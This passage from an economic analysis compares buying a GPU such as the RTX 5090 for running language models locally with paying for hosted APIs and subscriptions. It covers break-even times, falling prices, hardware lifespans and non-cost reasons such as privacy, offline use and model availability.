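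A subscription weakens the case for a card further. For the light user, the card would take 28 years to recover its cost against a $20 plan, and the Strix Halo machine would take about 15. For the coding-agent user, the card would take 2.8 years against a $200 plan, if the plan's limits allowed that much work. A large hosted open model is also cheap. At SemiAnalysis's running cost, GLM would handle all 800 coding requests for about $1.27 a day. If the provider charged three times that, the card would take almost five years to break even.

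Only much heavier use changes the result. If the card generated text for one person without a break, it would produce about 7.8 million tokens a day, which would cost $3.89 on Luna, and use $2.07 of electricity. Payback would take ten years. The overnight batches of 75 million tokens described earlier would cost $37.50 a night on Luna, so the card would break even in six months. OpenAI has offered half-price processing for jobs that can wait since 2024. If Luna qualifies, payback on the overnight batches would take a year.

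Someone who already owns the card for games pays only for electricity. When the card generates text for one user at 75% of its maximum speed, a million output tokens take about 1.8 kilowatt-hours, or 27 cents at the American rate used here. Luna charges 50 cents for the same number of tokens. Knoop and Holtmann report that commercial electricity costs about 27 cents per kilowatt-hour on average in the European Union and 40 cents in Germany and Italy. At those rates, the tokens would cost 48 and 71 cents, so a German owner could pay more for electricity than Luna charges. Reading prompts locally is much cheaper, and a million input tokens would cost less than a cent at the American rate.

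### When hosted prices keep falling

The calculations so far assume that API prices stay constant. Suppose instead that the price of a given ability falls by a factor *f* each year while the user's needs stay the same. The total the user will ever spend on the API is then finite:

**total future API bill = current yearly bill ÷ ln *f***

If this total is less than the price of the hardware, the hardware can never pay for itself. The table applies the formula to the coding-agent user at three rates from the earlier section on software. The threefold rate is the gain from software alone, the 4.6-fold rate is the total fall in price for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, and the 13-fold rate is Epoch AI's average across benchmarks.

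| Yearly fall in price | Total future bill on Sol | Total future bill on Fable 5.2 | Time for the card to break even with Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.5 months |
| 3-fold | $4,400 | $13,200 | 7.6 months |
| 4.6-fold | $3,200 | $9,500 | 9.4 months |
| 13-fold | $1,900 | $5,700 | Never |

If API prices stayed constant, the card would break even with Sol in 16 months. If they fell threefold a year, it would never break even, because a lifetime of the same work on hosted services would cost the user $4,400. Waiting a year would mean spending about $3,000 on the API, but the user could then buy a card if the shortage had ended.

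This effect is already visible in the coding-agent user's daily work, which would have cost $101 on Fable 5 in June and costs $40 on Fable 5.2. Most of that 61% drop came from cheaper cached input, and Anthropic cannot keep cutting the price of cached input by 80% every few months for long.

Two kinds of user benefit less from waiting. People who always want the newest frontier model don't benefit when a given level of ability gets cheaper, and Fable's prices for new input and output fell only 20% between June and November. Others use more tokens as prices drop, so their bills stay high. The coding-agent user's card would be busy for only about 1.3 hours a day, so it could handle two years of threefold growth in use with electricity as the only added cost.

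If a card's owner always runs the newest small model, the right comparison is the price of hosting a model of that size, which falls mainly as datacentre hardware gets cheaper. If that price falls 1.4-fold a year, all future bills would total about three times the current yearly bill, compared with less than one year's bill at the threefold rate.

### When hardware stops improving

A plateau in chip performance would let owners keep their cards longer. An RTX 5090 bought for $6,599 costs $6.03 a day over three years but $2.26 a day over eight. Old cards can already stay useful for this long. For example, the RTX 3090, released in 2020, can still run a four-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B at up to about 64 tokens per second.

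A longer card life could make buying worthwhile for the small office. If the shortage ended, the card would cost $2,000 again and the whole machine $3,400. With free maintenance, the machine would then break even with Luna after 7.7 years. The office would clearly lose money if it had to replace the card after three years, but would save slightly if the card lasted eight. A used card would also keep more of its value if new ones were hardly any better.

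This works only if hosted prices have stopped falling too. If Luna's price kept falling threefold a year, the office's total future bill would be about $500, and the hardware would not pay for itself within any realistic lifespan. The longer a card is kept, the more likely its fans or memory are to fail, and manufacturers eventually stop updating the software for old cards.

### Privacy, offline use and control

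Many buyers have reasons other than cost for owning hardware. Knoop and Holtmann present local hardware mainly as a way for small businesses to keep confidential data away from outside companies and comply with privacy law. Pan and colleagues cite research that found privacy concerns were slowing the adoption of language models in finance. A provider may also be unable to keep its promise to delete data. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the order remained in force for several months.

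Local models also work without an internet connection, which matters on ships, at remote sites and in buildings that ban outside connections. For most other people this is a small advantage, because major services rarely go down for long and a home PC can fail too.

Owners can also keep a model for as long as they like. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. According to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), the company has said it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, which guarantees customers only a year of access. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice, then restored it for paying users after complaints. A business that has tested a process with one model can avoid such changes by storing the parameters itself.

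Subscribers often complain about usage limits. paddo reports that two days after the release of Fable 5.1, users on a Reddit forum said they were using up a Max plan's five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. These were probably some of the heaviest users, and they could have continued by paying per token. A home card has no quota, but its speed limits how much work it can do.

Providers also restrict what their models will do. Anthropic offers only approved organisations Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 without its strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A security researcher without approval can run an open-weight model at home instead, but it would be much less capable.
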